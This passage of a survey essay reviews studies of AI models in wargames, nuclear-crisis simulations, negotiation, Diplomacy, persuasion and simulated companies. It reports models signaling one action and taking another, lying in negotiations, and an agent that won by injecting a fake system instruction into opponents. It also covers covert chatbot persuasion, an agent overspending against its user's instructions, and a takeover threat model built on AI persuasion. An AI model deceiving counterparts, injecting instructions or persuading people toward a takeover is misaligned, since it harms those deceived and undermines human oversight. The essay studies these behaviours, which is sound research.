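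In the first move, the teams recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. Researchers varied the weapon's accuracy and its crew's level of training. In the second move's scenario, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it had misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia. The teams then planned for a China that wanted either to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

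GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each received the same material as the experts, simulated the discussion of a six-person team and chose from the same 21 actions. The models and the experts never played against each other. There was no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose 16 of the actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. Both the experts and the models responded to China's posture in the second move.

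On the other actions, the models differed from the experts and from one another. All of them were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon choose targets automatically. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalation.

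The simulated discussions were much less humanlike than the choices. Team members made short statements and hardly ever disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing every member as a strict pacifist, or every member as an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change the team's choices. Simulating a discussion generally led to more aggressive choices than asking for the decision directly.

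These models are long out of date. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, March 2026) compared six newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, with groups of students in four crisis simulations about the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and an American wildfire. Each group represented one country or organization and chose an economic, a security and a political action from menus. In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students 25% to 54% of the time. In the second round, which the wildfire simulation did not have, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%.

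Each menu had three to six options, so random choices would match the students' 17% to 33% of the time, which is about the level of agreement in the second round. Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people update their strategies differently as a crisis becomes more complicated. The drop may also be due to the procedure, because the students discussed the first-round results before choosing again, whereas a model given the published prompt chooses for both rounds in a single answer. Judging by the number of decisions, each model was compared with only one student group per actor, and nobody measured how often two student groups would have agreed.

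All six models, like the students, chose more severe actions in the second round. The models mostly explained their choices in terms of stability and cooperation, so their explanations would be a poor guide to how far they were escalating.

### Three models in a nuclear crisis

In the study that attracted most attention, no people played at all. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each turn, both sides completed three phases:

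1. **Reflection.** The model assesses the situation, the opponent's credibility and its own skill at judging both.
2. **Forecast.** It predicts the opponent's next action and states how confident it is.
3. **Decision.** It announces a public signal of what it intends to do, and privately chooses an action, which may be different.

Neither side saw the other's choice until both had committed. The actions came from a ladder of 30 options. Payne assigned each option a value, from −95 for complete surrender through 450 for a limited nuclear strike to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only descriptions of the options. Because signals and actions used the same ladder, he could measure deception. A model that signaled nuclear posturing (175) and then threatened the enemy's cities (850) exceeded its signal by 675 points. Nuclear-level actions also carried a 5–15% risk of an accident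 that moved the action further up the ladder, and only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental.

At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. These figures make the models look more alike than they were, because a game counts even if only one player escalates that far. Claude crossed the tactical threshold in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated a less severe choice. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

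The models' written reasoning contained detailed and often accurate assessments of their opponents. Claude, for example, noticed that GPT-5.2 kept doing less than it threatened. Claude's own actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but 70% of its mid-level actions went further than it had signaled, and its opponents failed to adapt. Claude's forecasts of its opponent's action were off by an average of 85 points on the ladder, compared with 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini.

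The worst misreadings came near deadlines. At turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory. It took GPT-5.2's failure to act on an earlier threat as a sign of weakening resolve, though it noted that desperation might change that, and it forecast that GPT-5.2 would carry out a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened Claude's cities and won. The models in the simulated Freeciv worlds misjudged new information in much the same way.

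Payne had the models write their assessments before deciding, so the assessments could not have been made up afterwards to justify the decisions. However, the assessments may still not have determined what the models decided. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 repeatedly described how its position was getting worse and then acted with the same restraint as before.

### Where the escalation comes from

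*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera, Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues, had found that all five models it tested escalated in some form, with arms races and, in rare cases, nuclear use. League and Dawson expected the same. In their game, two nuclear-armed states had a long-standing border dispute, and the AI players set their own goals and wrote their moves freely. The states carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave one of the states, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and the crisis ended even more calmly. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

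League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the goals a game sets rather than from the models. They ran each version of their game only a few times. In Payne's game, unlike theirs, players had set goals and chose from a menu, and League and Dawson accept that they can't tell which of these two differences mattered.

Payne's rules support their suggestion. The side that chooses the higher-numbered action gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points wins the game. If one side launches a conventional assault (80) and the other a limited nuclear strike (450), the second gains territory. If both choose 450, the gap disappears. Nuclear combat wears down both sides' forces, but territory decides the winner. Threats against cities also have little effect on territory until someone has used a nuclear weapon, which gives players another reason to use one. The scenarios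 add to the pressure to use nuclear weapons. In one, players are told that a nuclear attack is imminent and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". The 95% figure therefore partly reflects the game's rules and scenarios.

Panda and Reddie put more weight on the models' training data. Classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Officials' private doubts seldom appear in the data. Payne points to a later stage of training, in which human raters reward the answers they prefer. He thinks this made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but only until a deadline made defeat certain.

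In Payne's simulations, escalation depended on both the model and the situation. In the same scenario about a threatened alliance, with identical rules, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling. But GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadline may not have been the only cause, because the games with deadlines also had different stories.

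*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes an experiment in which the incentive and the resulting behavior were both the opposite. ChatGPT played Russia against 15 defense attachés and senior military representatives from NATO countries, under instructions that explicitly penalized escalation. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. For five turns, ChatGPT kept its pressure below the level of open conflict. It invented legal claims, cut energy exports and sent underwater drones that Russia could deny owning. Specialists on Russia found it too logical and measured, partly because it never made a nuclear threat.

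League and Dawson propose an inexpensive experiment to settle part of the question. Researchers would run a few hundred games with the same model and scenario, varying only whether players choose from a menu of moves and whether the game sets their goals. If nuclear use depended on the goals, with or without a menu, the earlier results would mostly reflect how those studies were designed.

### Whether the games say anything about human crises

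Panda and Reddie object that treating games between language models as wargames is a category error. They argue that a wargame is a method for studying how people think under pressure, so a game without people provides data about models instead. Humans will control nuclear crises for the foreseeable future. Cohen (2026) argues in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that even a model that copied human decisions well would not capture how strange people are. The simulated teams that behaved the same whether their members were pacifists or sociopaths are good evidence for this view.

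Payne agrees that the models differ from people, and presents his results partly as a description of how they differ. He argues that if researchers can learn where the models reason like people, they could use thousands of cheap games to explore crises that nobody can safely stage. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), he gives a second reason to study the models, which applies even if they don't reason like people. They are starting to advise human strategists, so their tendency to deceive or take risks matters in itself. League and Dawson make a similar case for studying "decision-maker cognition", whether the decision-maker is a person, a machine or a mixed team.

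The objection is strong against using these games to predict what a human president would do, because there is no human nuclear war to calibrate them against. It is much weaker when the games test AI, because such a test is supposed to produce data about AI. But it is hard to tell which of the AI's traits the data describe.

### Escalating and playing well

Payne's results show that a model's propensity to escalate can vary independently of its skill at winning. In the table below, the average action is a position on his ladder, and wins exclude games in which a model played itself.

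| Model | Average action, no deadline | Wins, no deadline | Average action, deadline | Wins, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 6 of 6 | 198 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 0 of 4 | 200 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 1 of 4 | 180 | 3 of 8 |

Claude escalated about as much in both kinds of game, but it won all of the first kind and a third of the second. Gemini escalated about as much as Claude and won half as many games overall. GPT-5.2 lost when it was much more restrained than its opponents and mostly won when it matched them, as one would expect when the rules give territory to the side that escalates further. The samples are small, and Payne cautions that 21 games can't support all of his findings statistically.

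Winning under these rules may also be bad strategy. A government that gained a border province through a nuclear strike would win Payne's game, but it could easily be worse off than if it had given up the province. A model that loses because it refuses to escalate may lack skill, or it may be pursuing a goal that the score doesn't measure.

*Age of LLM* (2026) shows how hard it can be to separate aggression from competence. In this strategy game, each side sees only part of the map, and the models won 46 of 54 matches by nuclear attack and only 4 by conventional conquest. Nuclear attack is one of the game's ways to win, so using it is no sign of recklessness, though a researcher who only counted nuclear attacks would call the models aggressive. Conventional conquest may be the better strategy, since those victories took about 12 turns on average and the nuclear ones about 19, but four victories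 are too few to show that the other models should have tried it.

Some recent tests assess how models answer questions, not whether they can win. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), published in December with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, examines their answers on nuclear policy. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) reports that three faculty panels at the college gave four AI systems the oral examination that senior officers take at the end of their course. All four passed without access to the course materials. Examiners can expose a weak argument, but they don't change their plans to exploit it, as an enemy would.

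### What a test of skill needs

A test of strategic skill needs a scored objective, and players need to know beforehand how it will be scored. Otherwise, a cautious player and a bold one may be pursuing different goals. The test also needs human opponents, because beating other models shows only which model is best.

Players must play each other many times and swap sides. In one scenario of *WGSR-Bench* (2025), a language-model agent lost every game against the built-in red opponent and won every game against the blue one, so testing it on only one side would not have measured its skill. A program or an independent panel should decide what happens in the game, for the reason Matlin gives.

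Several studies in 2026 met most of these conditions but used no human opponents. In the strategy game *TextCraft* (2026), OpenAI's Astra won 96 of 100 games against other models. Its opening relied on units called marauders, and Claude Fable had some success building strikers to attack them, though the same tactic failed in another game. *GENSTRAT* (2026) covered 50 games and 40,412 matches among 12 models, which swapped sides within each pair of matches. The models had no memory of earlier matches, so they could not learn an opponent's habits.

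Two studies put models against people. In one, *RuleSmith* (2026), three volunteers won 55 of 60 games against a model with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) and 48 of 60 against one with 8 billion. Both models were tiny by current standards.

The other study has a broader human sample. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) organized a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing limited resources. Each player distributes 100 campaign trips among nine states without seeing the opponent's plan. The player who makes more trips to a state wins it, and the player who wins more states wins the match. An even split gives each state 11 trips, with one left over. The winning human plan was 2, 22, 3, 14, 22, 17, 15, 4 and 1, which puts few trips into four states and beats an even split in the other five.

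The final tournament matched each of 207 human plans and 207 plans from 26 models against all the others. The top ten plans were all human. More than a quarter of the models' plans were close to an even split, compared with 7% of the human plans.

People did less well overall than the top ten suggests. Every match awards one point in total, so the published model scores imply that the average human plan earned about 238 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's plans averaged 294, Grok 4's 291, GPT-5's 277 and o3's 268. The best models of late 2025 did better than the typical participant but worse than the best participants, while much weaker models pulled down the AI average. The participants were volunteers, many of them students, competing for a popular science book.

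| Study | Scored objective | Human opponents | Repeated play | Main limit as a test of skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamparth and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No best action |
| Payne | Yes | No | 21 games | Rules reward escalation |
| Wolfe | No | Yes | One game | Experts judged realism, not success |
| *TextCraft* | Yes | No | Yes | Compares models only |
| *GENSTRAT* | Yes | No | Yes | No memory between matches |
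| *RuleSmith* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very small models |
| Dagaev and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | One decision, with no chance to adapt |

None of these studies put a leading 2026 model against professional wargamers in a long, scored game. Wolfe's came closest in setting, and in it ChatGPT caused its human opponents real trouble. When Norway tried to board the drilling platform, ChatGPT responded with a protest at the United Nations and staged film of the incident, and the NATO players split over whether to keep pushing or hold back. But experts found it unclear what outcome ChatGPT's moves were meant to achieve. At one point it proposed an Arctic environmental conference that had no apparent connection to any Russian goal. Dividing an alliance is also useful in negotiation, where players can at least count what they gained. The board game Diplomacy combines wargaming and negotiation.

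## Negotiation, alliances and persuasion

A negotiation is easier to score than a wargame because researchers can calculate what each side gained from the deal. In one-off deals, a leading model from 2025 bargained about as well as trained business students. AI systems also persuade strangers by text better than professional persuaders. Researchers have much less evidence on whether AI systems can build an alliance with people or keep a business partner for years.

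### How to score a deal

Suppose the bicycle maker can get motors elsewhere for $400 each, and the supplier can sell its motors to the rival for $300 each. The bicycle maker should refuse any price above $400, and the supplier any price below $300. These limits are their reservation prices, and a deal at any price between them, a range called the bargaining zone, benefits both sides.

At a price of $340, the bicycle maker gains $60 per motor and the supplier gains $40. Their total surplus is $100 at any price in the zone, so haggling over the price only divides it. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, a benchmark that uses business-school negotiation exercises, measure each side's result as a share of the surplus:

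share = (value of the deal to that side − value of walking away) / total surplus of both sides.

The bicycle maker's share is 60%.

Failed deals also count, because neither side gains anything from them. A tough negotiator who wins 60% of the surplus but closes 70% of deals gains $42 per motor on average, less than the $47.50 gained by a milder one who wins 50% and closes 95%. But a high deal rate is not always good. If the rival offers the supplier $420, the bargaining zone disappears, and any deal leaves at least one side worse off than walking away.

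When two parties negotiate over several issues, they can increase the total surplus. Suppose faster delivery is worth $30 per motor to the bicycle maker and costs the supplier $10. At $360 with fast delivery, the bicycle maker gains $70 and the supplier $50, so both do better than at $340 with slow delivery. The slow deal achieves $100 of a possible $120, an efficiency of 83%. Finding such trades is difficult because neither side wants to reveal how much it cares about each issue.

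A third party can make the division unstable. Suppose the bicycle maker, the motor supplier and a battery maker can earn $120,000 from a joint project, and any two of them can earn $90,000 without the third. An equal split gives each firm $40,000, but two of them could leave and take $45,000 each. The excluded firm could then offer one of those two $50,000 and keep $40,000. Under any division of the $120,000, some pair could earn more by leaving, because keeping every pair in would mean giving each pair at least $90,000, which requires $135,000 in total. A negotiator in this position has to get into the winning group and stop its partners from leaving.

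### Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy tests how well players negotiate, form alliances and persuade. Seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. In each turn they negotiate, often in private, then write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province fails without support from another unit, which can belong to another player. Nobody can conquer much of Europe alone, but no rule enforces promises, and an ally who offers support can attack instead.

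In 2022, Meta's system Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an anonymous online Diplomacy league. Its average score was about 26%, compared with 12% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) notes that Cicero combined a small language model with a separate planning program and needed extensive training on human games. It also cites a 2024 analysis by Wongkamjan and colleagues, which found that Cicero won mainly through better strategy and less through communication. This makes its ranking weaker evidence of skill at building alliances.

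Duffy and colleagues built a scaffold that describes the Diplomacy board in text, so that language models can play without special training. Each model they tested played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Larger models generally scored higher, though the game software rejected 6% to 14% of their orders as invalid. When Devstral-Small itself played France, a prompt that demanded constant attack raised its wins from 3 in 10 games to 9 in 10.

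Negotiation did not always help the stronger player. Without messages, OpenAI's o3 outscored the Chinese model Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points (p = 0.021), but with messages its lead was only 0.65 points, which could easily be due to chance. The other players stayed friendly to o3 even when its army was large, and Duffy and colleagues suggest that this goodwill made it reluctant to take its allies' territory. That reluctance is a weakness in a game with one winner, though a real government might be right to keep its allies even if that meant forgoing some territory.

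In another experiment, every other power began as Turkey's enemy, and the model playing Turkey had to win them over. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason or fairness. A fake administrator's command telling the other players to obey Turkey worked about as often as the best honest or dishonest argument, and moved their allegiance more than twice as far. A human player would probably dismiss such a command, so a model's success at persuading other models is a poor guide to its success with people. No people played in any of these games, so Cicero's league remains the better human comparison, even though the system is four years old.

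### Bargaining against trained students

Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 negotiate with students who were finishing a negotiation course at an American business school. In a negotiation over the price of a property, GPT-5 won 60.3% of the surplus and the students won 39.7%. The students received extra coaching for a job negotiation with several issues and won 53.8%, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

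The property result has a weakness because the students were always the sellers and GPT-5 was always the buyer. If the scenario favored buyers, GPT-5 would have won more than half without bargaining any better. The job negotiation is the fairer comparison because it assigned roles at random, but with only 40 sessions it could have missed a modest difference in either direction.

Zhu and colleagues also compared the joint surplus that pairs of students and pairs of copies of the same model created in another job negotiation. Student pairs achieved 87% of the maximum, GPT-5 pairs 96%, and Claude Opus 4.5 pairs 80%. A scaffold that tracked the other side's preferences and planned each round raised Claude's result to 90% but hardly changed GPT-5's, which had little room to improve.

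In games between models, those that lied more than their opponents won a slightly larger share, and those that behaved in ways likely to earn a good reputation won a smaller one. Lying was often more common in negotiations over price alone, where a claim about costs or another buyer's offer is hard to check. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate, as judged by another language model, was 23% in negotiations over several issues and 50% in those over price alone. None of these models had to negotiate again with an opponent that they knew remembered their lies.

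### The MIT negotiation competition

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which people from around the world wrote instructions for AI negotiators. Participants practiced on the sale of a used lamp and then on a rental contract before submitting one prompt for three scored negotiations. One was over the price of a chair. The other two covered several issues, one between a landlord and a tenant and the other between a recruiter and a job candidate. Every agent negotiated with every other agent. The first report covered about 120,000 negotiations, and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) gives the final count as 182,812.

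The judges scored each agent on the value it won for itself, the value it created with the other side, how the other side felt afterwards and how quickly the two sides agreed. Vaccaro and colleagues also had a language model rate each prompt for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and self-interest).

Warm agents reached deals more often than colder agents but won less from each one. In negotiations with several issues, the extra deals more than made up for this. Dominant agents won more from each deal but created less value with the other side. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that an agent called "The Art of the Deal", told to use ruthless tactics, did badly because its opponents kept walking away. "Therapist 2.0", told to build rapport and then get as much value as possible from the deal, did well at both.

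Two other successful agents relied on methods that suit AI. The overall winner, NegoMate, worked through its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before each negotiation. Human negotiators know they should do this but often skip it. Inject+Voss sent its opponents a message that looked like a system instruction, telling them to list their offers from first to last and promising that Inject+Voss would not see the answer. It won more value for itself than any other agent, but ranked in the bottom 4% on opponents' ratings of how they felt about the negotiation.

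The link between warmth and success may not be causal. Participants could write whatever they liked, so those who wrote warm prompts may also have written prompts that were better in other ways. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and current models may not walk away from rudeness or obey a fake instruction as readily. Another limit is that a side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating however coldly the other side behaves, as Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

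### Agents that bargain for real people

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted, and Anthropic gave each agent a budget of $100. The agents then posted listings and haggled without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard identical to the one the buyer already owned. The employees exchanged the goods afterwards.

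Anthropic ran the market four times to see whether a stronger model would get better terms. Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone in two runs, including the one that counted. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences were roughly 13% of the mean price, which was about $20.

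People with the weaker agent hardly noticed. Participants rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. If people had no real preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time. However, the participants were colleagues trading things they mostly wanted to get rid of, and nobody exchanged goods in the mixed runs, so they had less reason to compare prices than a firm buying thousands of motors would.

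Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes research in which buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more in retail negotiations. In one example, an agent caused a larger loss by not following its user's instructions, agreeing to pay $900 for a phone when the user wanted to spend $500.

Liang and Xu found that the stronger model does not always win the larger share of the surplus. They ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models over a supply contract in which only the buyer knew how high demand was. The strongest models never accepted a contract that lost money for one side, while the weakest did so in 19% of cases. But the split depended heavily on which company had made the model. When two copies of a model negotiated, the buyer won an average of 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba's strongest model won only 27% when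 it sold to strong models from the other companies. Project Deal compared two models from one company, so it could not have detected differences between companies.

The instructions also mattered more in Liang and Xu's experiment than in Project Deal. The largest influence on the division was how patient each agent was told to be, and both sides knew this. In Project Deal, people who asked for aggressive bargaining did not get significantly better prices. A request to "negotiate hard" may be too vague to change much, whereas when one side is known to be willing to wait, the other knows that delay will not produce a concession.

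Two studies examine bargaining in groups rather than between one buyer and one seller. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people bargained in groups of three and could use an AI as an adviser, a coach or a delegate that acted for them. The AI's proposals created more joint surplus than people's own, but people often changed or ignored its advice, so the gains were larger when it acted directly. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) finds that even an AI that bargains well can be at a disadvantage, because people may be less willing to deal with it. In one version of the experiment, players with a human label offered an average of 3.3 points to opponents with a human label and 2.4 to those with an AI label.

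### AI against professional persuaders

Persuasion helps in bargaining, but it can also do things that no deal could, such as change what a person wants. The strongest comparison between AI and expert persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In its first three experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation of about 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was an AI or a human. The human persuaders could win cash prizes, and the debaters among them chose the issues and prepared for weeks.

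| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. During coaching, they practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. No individual persuader reliably outperformed the AI average.

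The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 90 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and across groups the number of claims closely predicted the persuasive effect. Accuracy mattered little, because people could hardly tell true claims from false ones.

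Whether the contest was fair depends on what it is meant to show. Canvassers usually talk to people face to face, and the experiment stopped everyone from pasting in prepared text, so it didn't test the humans at their usual work. But a campaign that wants to text a million voters cares about results in that medium, where the AI's speed is a real advantage. The experiment is weaker evidence that AI understands people better than an expert does.

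The fourth experiment measured behavior. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children competed against Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7. A pound is a small sum, but the result shows that the AI's effect extended beyond survey answers.

Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the first three experiments again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

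### When people choose what to talk about

Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead gave 3,160 people a general-purpose assistant. For some of them, the assistant covertly argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

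After eight weeks, the covert arguments had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, those effects would be shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw a mention of the policy, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings.

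Rarity explains only part of the difference. The estimated effect on people who did receive the covert argument was 0.068, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's. The covert argument was a passing mention, much shorter than the sustained argument in the open conversation. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some people had received the covert argument weeks earlier and its effect had probably faded.

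People in the covert group were also more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were small, at about 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations, but the instruction was deliberately restrained. A company that pushed harder would probably persuade more people and alert more of them. Hackenburg and colleagues caution against relying on this suspicion as a defense, because earlier research did not find that labeling a message as AI-generated made it less persuasive.

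### Persuasion as a route to takeover

Linch (2026) argues in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, an essay for Forethought, that AI could soon persuade better than any human, and that many of the most likely early paths to a takeover depend on this skill. Linch defines persuasion broadly to include lying, selective use of true facts, building movements and changing what people expect others to do. For example, a coup can succeed because each general believes that all the others support it.

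Linch calls an AI's persuasion "superhuman" if it is better than the best people's on several important dimensions. An AI much better at diplomacy than the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai would be an example, and its words would not need to work like hypnosis. Linch rates AI systems of mid-2026 between professionals and the best humans at persuasion in laboratory conversations, but only between ordinary people and professionals in the real world. One reason for the lower estimate is that industries that depend on persuasion have adopted AI no faster than other office work has. Linch wrote most of the essay before new evidence in November that AI is speeding up AI research, and now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated research.

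The small effects in Velez and colleagues' experiment are a good argument against fears of covert mass persuasion through chatbots. They are less reassuring about a takeover, which might depend on a few people who already ask an AI for advice. The covert chatbot was limited mainly because hardly anyone raised the subject, but a general who asks an AI adviser whether the other generals are loyal has already raised it.

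The difficulty also depends on how many people the AI must persuade. If the plan needs all five of a group of commanders, and the AI has an independent 50% chance with each, it succeeds about 3% of the time. If it needs any one of twenty engineers to hand over a password, a 10% chance with each gives it an 88% chance of success. However, anyone who refuses has a reason to report the attempt, and colleagues who talk to each other do not decide independently. Existing experiments provide little evidence about either case, because they measure the average change in strangers' opinions and do not involve persuading anyone to take a serious risk.

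### Deals that last

A one-off test can reward behavior that would ruin a firm. Suppose the motor supplier earns $40,000 a year from an honest relationship with the bicycle maker, or $100,000 once by cheating, after which the bicycle maker leaves. Cheating earns more only if the honest relationship would have lasted two years or less. "Inject+Voss" took the most value in a competition where other agents could not refuse to negotiate with it again. Vaccaro and colleagues call for tests in which agents remember past dealings. Those tests would also need to let agents warn one another, because a supplier that cheats one customer can lose others who hear about it.

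Diplomacy and most bargaining experiments don't capture how real agreements are enforced. Diplomacy has no enforcement, so any promise can be a lie, while most bargaining experiments treat the agreed price as final. Real contracts fall between the two, and a skilled negotiator considers before signing what will happen if one side doesn't deliver as agreed. If the motors arrive three weeks late, the bicycle maker has to decide whether to sue, demand a discount or forgive the delay, and the supplier knows that a lawsuit would cost more than the motors are worth.

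Organizations also negotiate through many people. The bicycle maker's buyer may want a deal that the finance director rejects, and the supplier's sales staff may be able to use that disagreement. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already have AI agents that negotiate with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan. Liang and Xu deliberately left out the approval rules, cost checks and human sign-off that surround such systems, to see how the models bargain by themselves. Their comparison of models is cleaner as a result, but it is weaker evidence of how a firm using one would do. An agent that gets a low price by ordering two years' worth of motors scores well, but the firm may run out of cash before it sells the bikes.

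## Running a simulated company

Simulated companies test whether an agent can make its deals, prices and spending fit together over months or years, with the firm's money as the score. In 2026 the best models sometimes made large profits in these tests, but their results varied widely between runs, and simple programs with fixed rules did better than most of them.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure of how long a task AI can complete is METR's time horizon. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of its paper on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. METR times people on many tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate. In simplified form, the curve is

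chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours has an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a person 6.75 hours, and a 95% chance only if the task takes about 1.4 hours. The hours measure difficulty in human working time, so they don't show how long the model itself works.

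In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. These horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, a roughly tenfold increase each year. At that rate, they would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, around October 2028.

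A model with that horizon might still be unable to run a firm for a year. Management consists of thousands of short tasks, and much of the difficulty comes from how they affect one another. A programmer can test a finished program by running it, but a manager with a new pricing plan has to wait for customers and rivals to respond.

Small risks also add up. Suppose an agent makes one set of decisions a week for 500 days and has a 99% chance each week of avoiding a mistake that ruins the firm. Its chance of surviving all 71 weeks is about 49%. Real firms recover from most mistakes, so a manager who notices trouble early can survive more of them. A success rate on separate tasks doesn't measure this ability to notice mistakes and recover from them.

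METR's newer tests include some tasks that call for judgment. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

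Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overstate how long a task AI can handle in real work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task length was 33 times what OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times what Google measured in its own. Part of the gap may come from how the extrapolations convert models' scores on other benchmarks into hours on METR's scale. Some overstatement is still plausible, because work inside a company is messier than a test that a program can score.

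### A software company for 500 days

Researchers at Princeton University released CEO-Bench in June 2026 to test longer chains of decisions. According to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*, an agent runs NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the agent's score is the company's cash after 500 simulated days. If the balance falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends.

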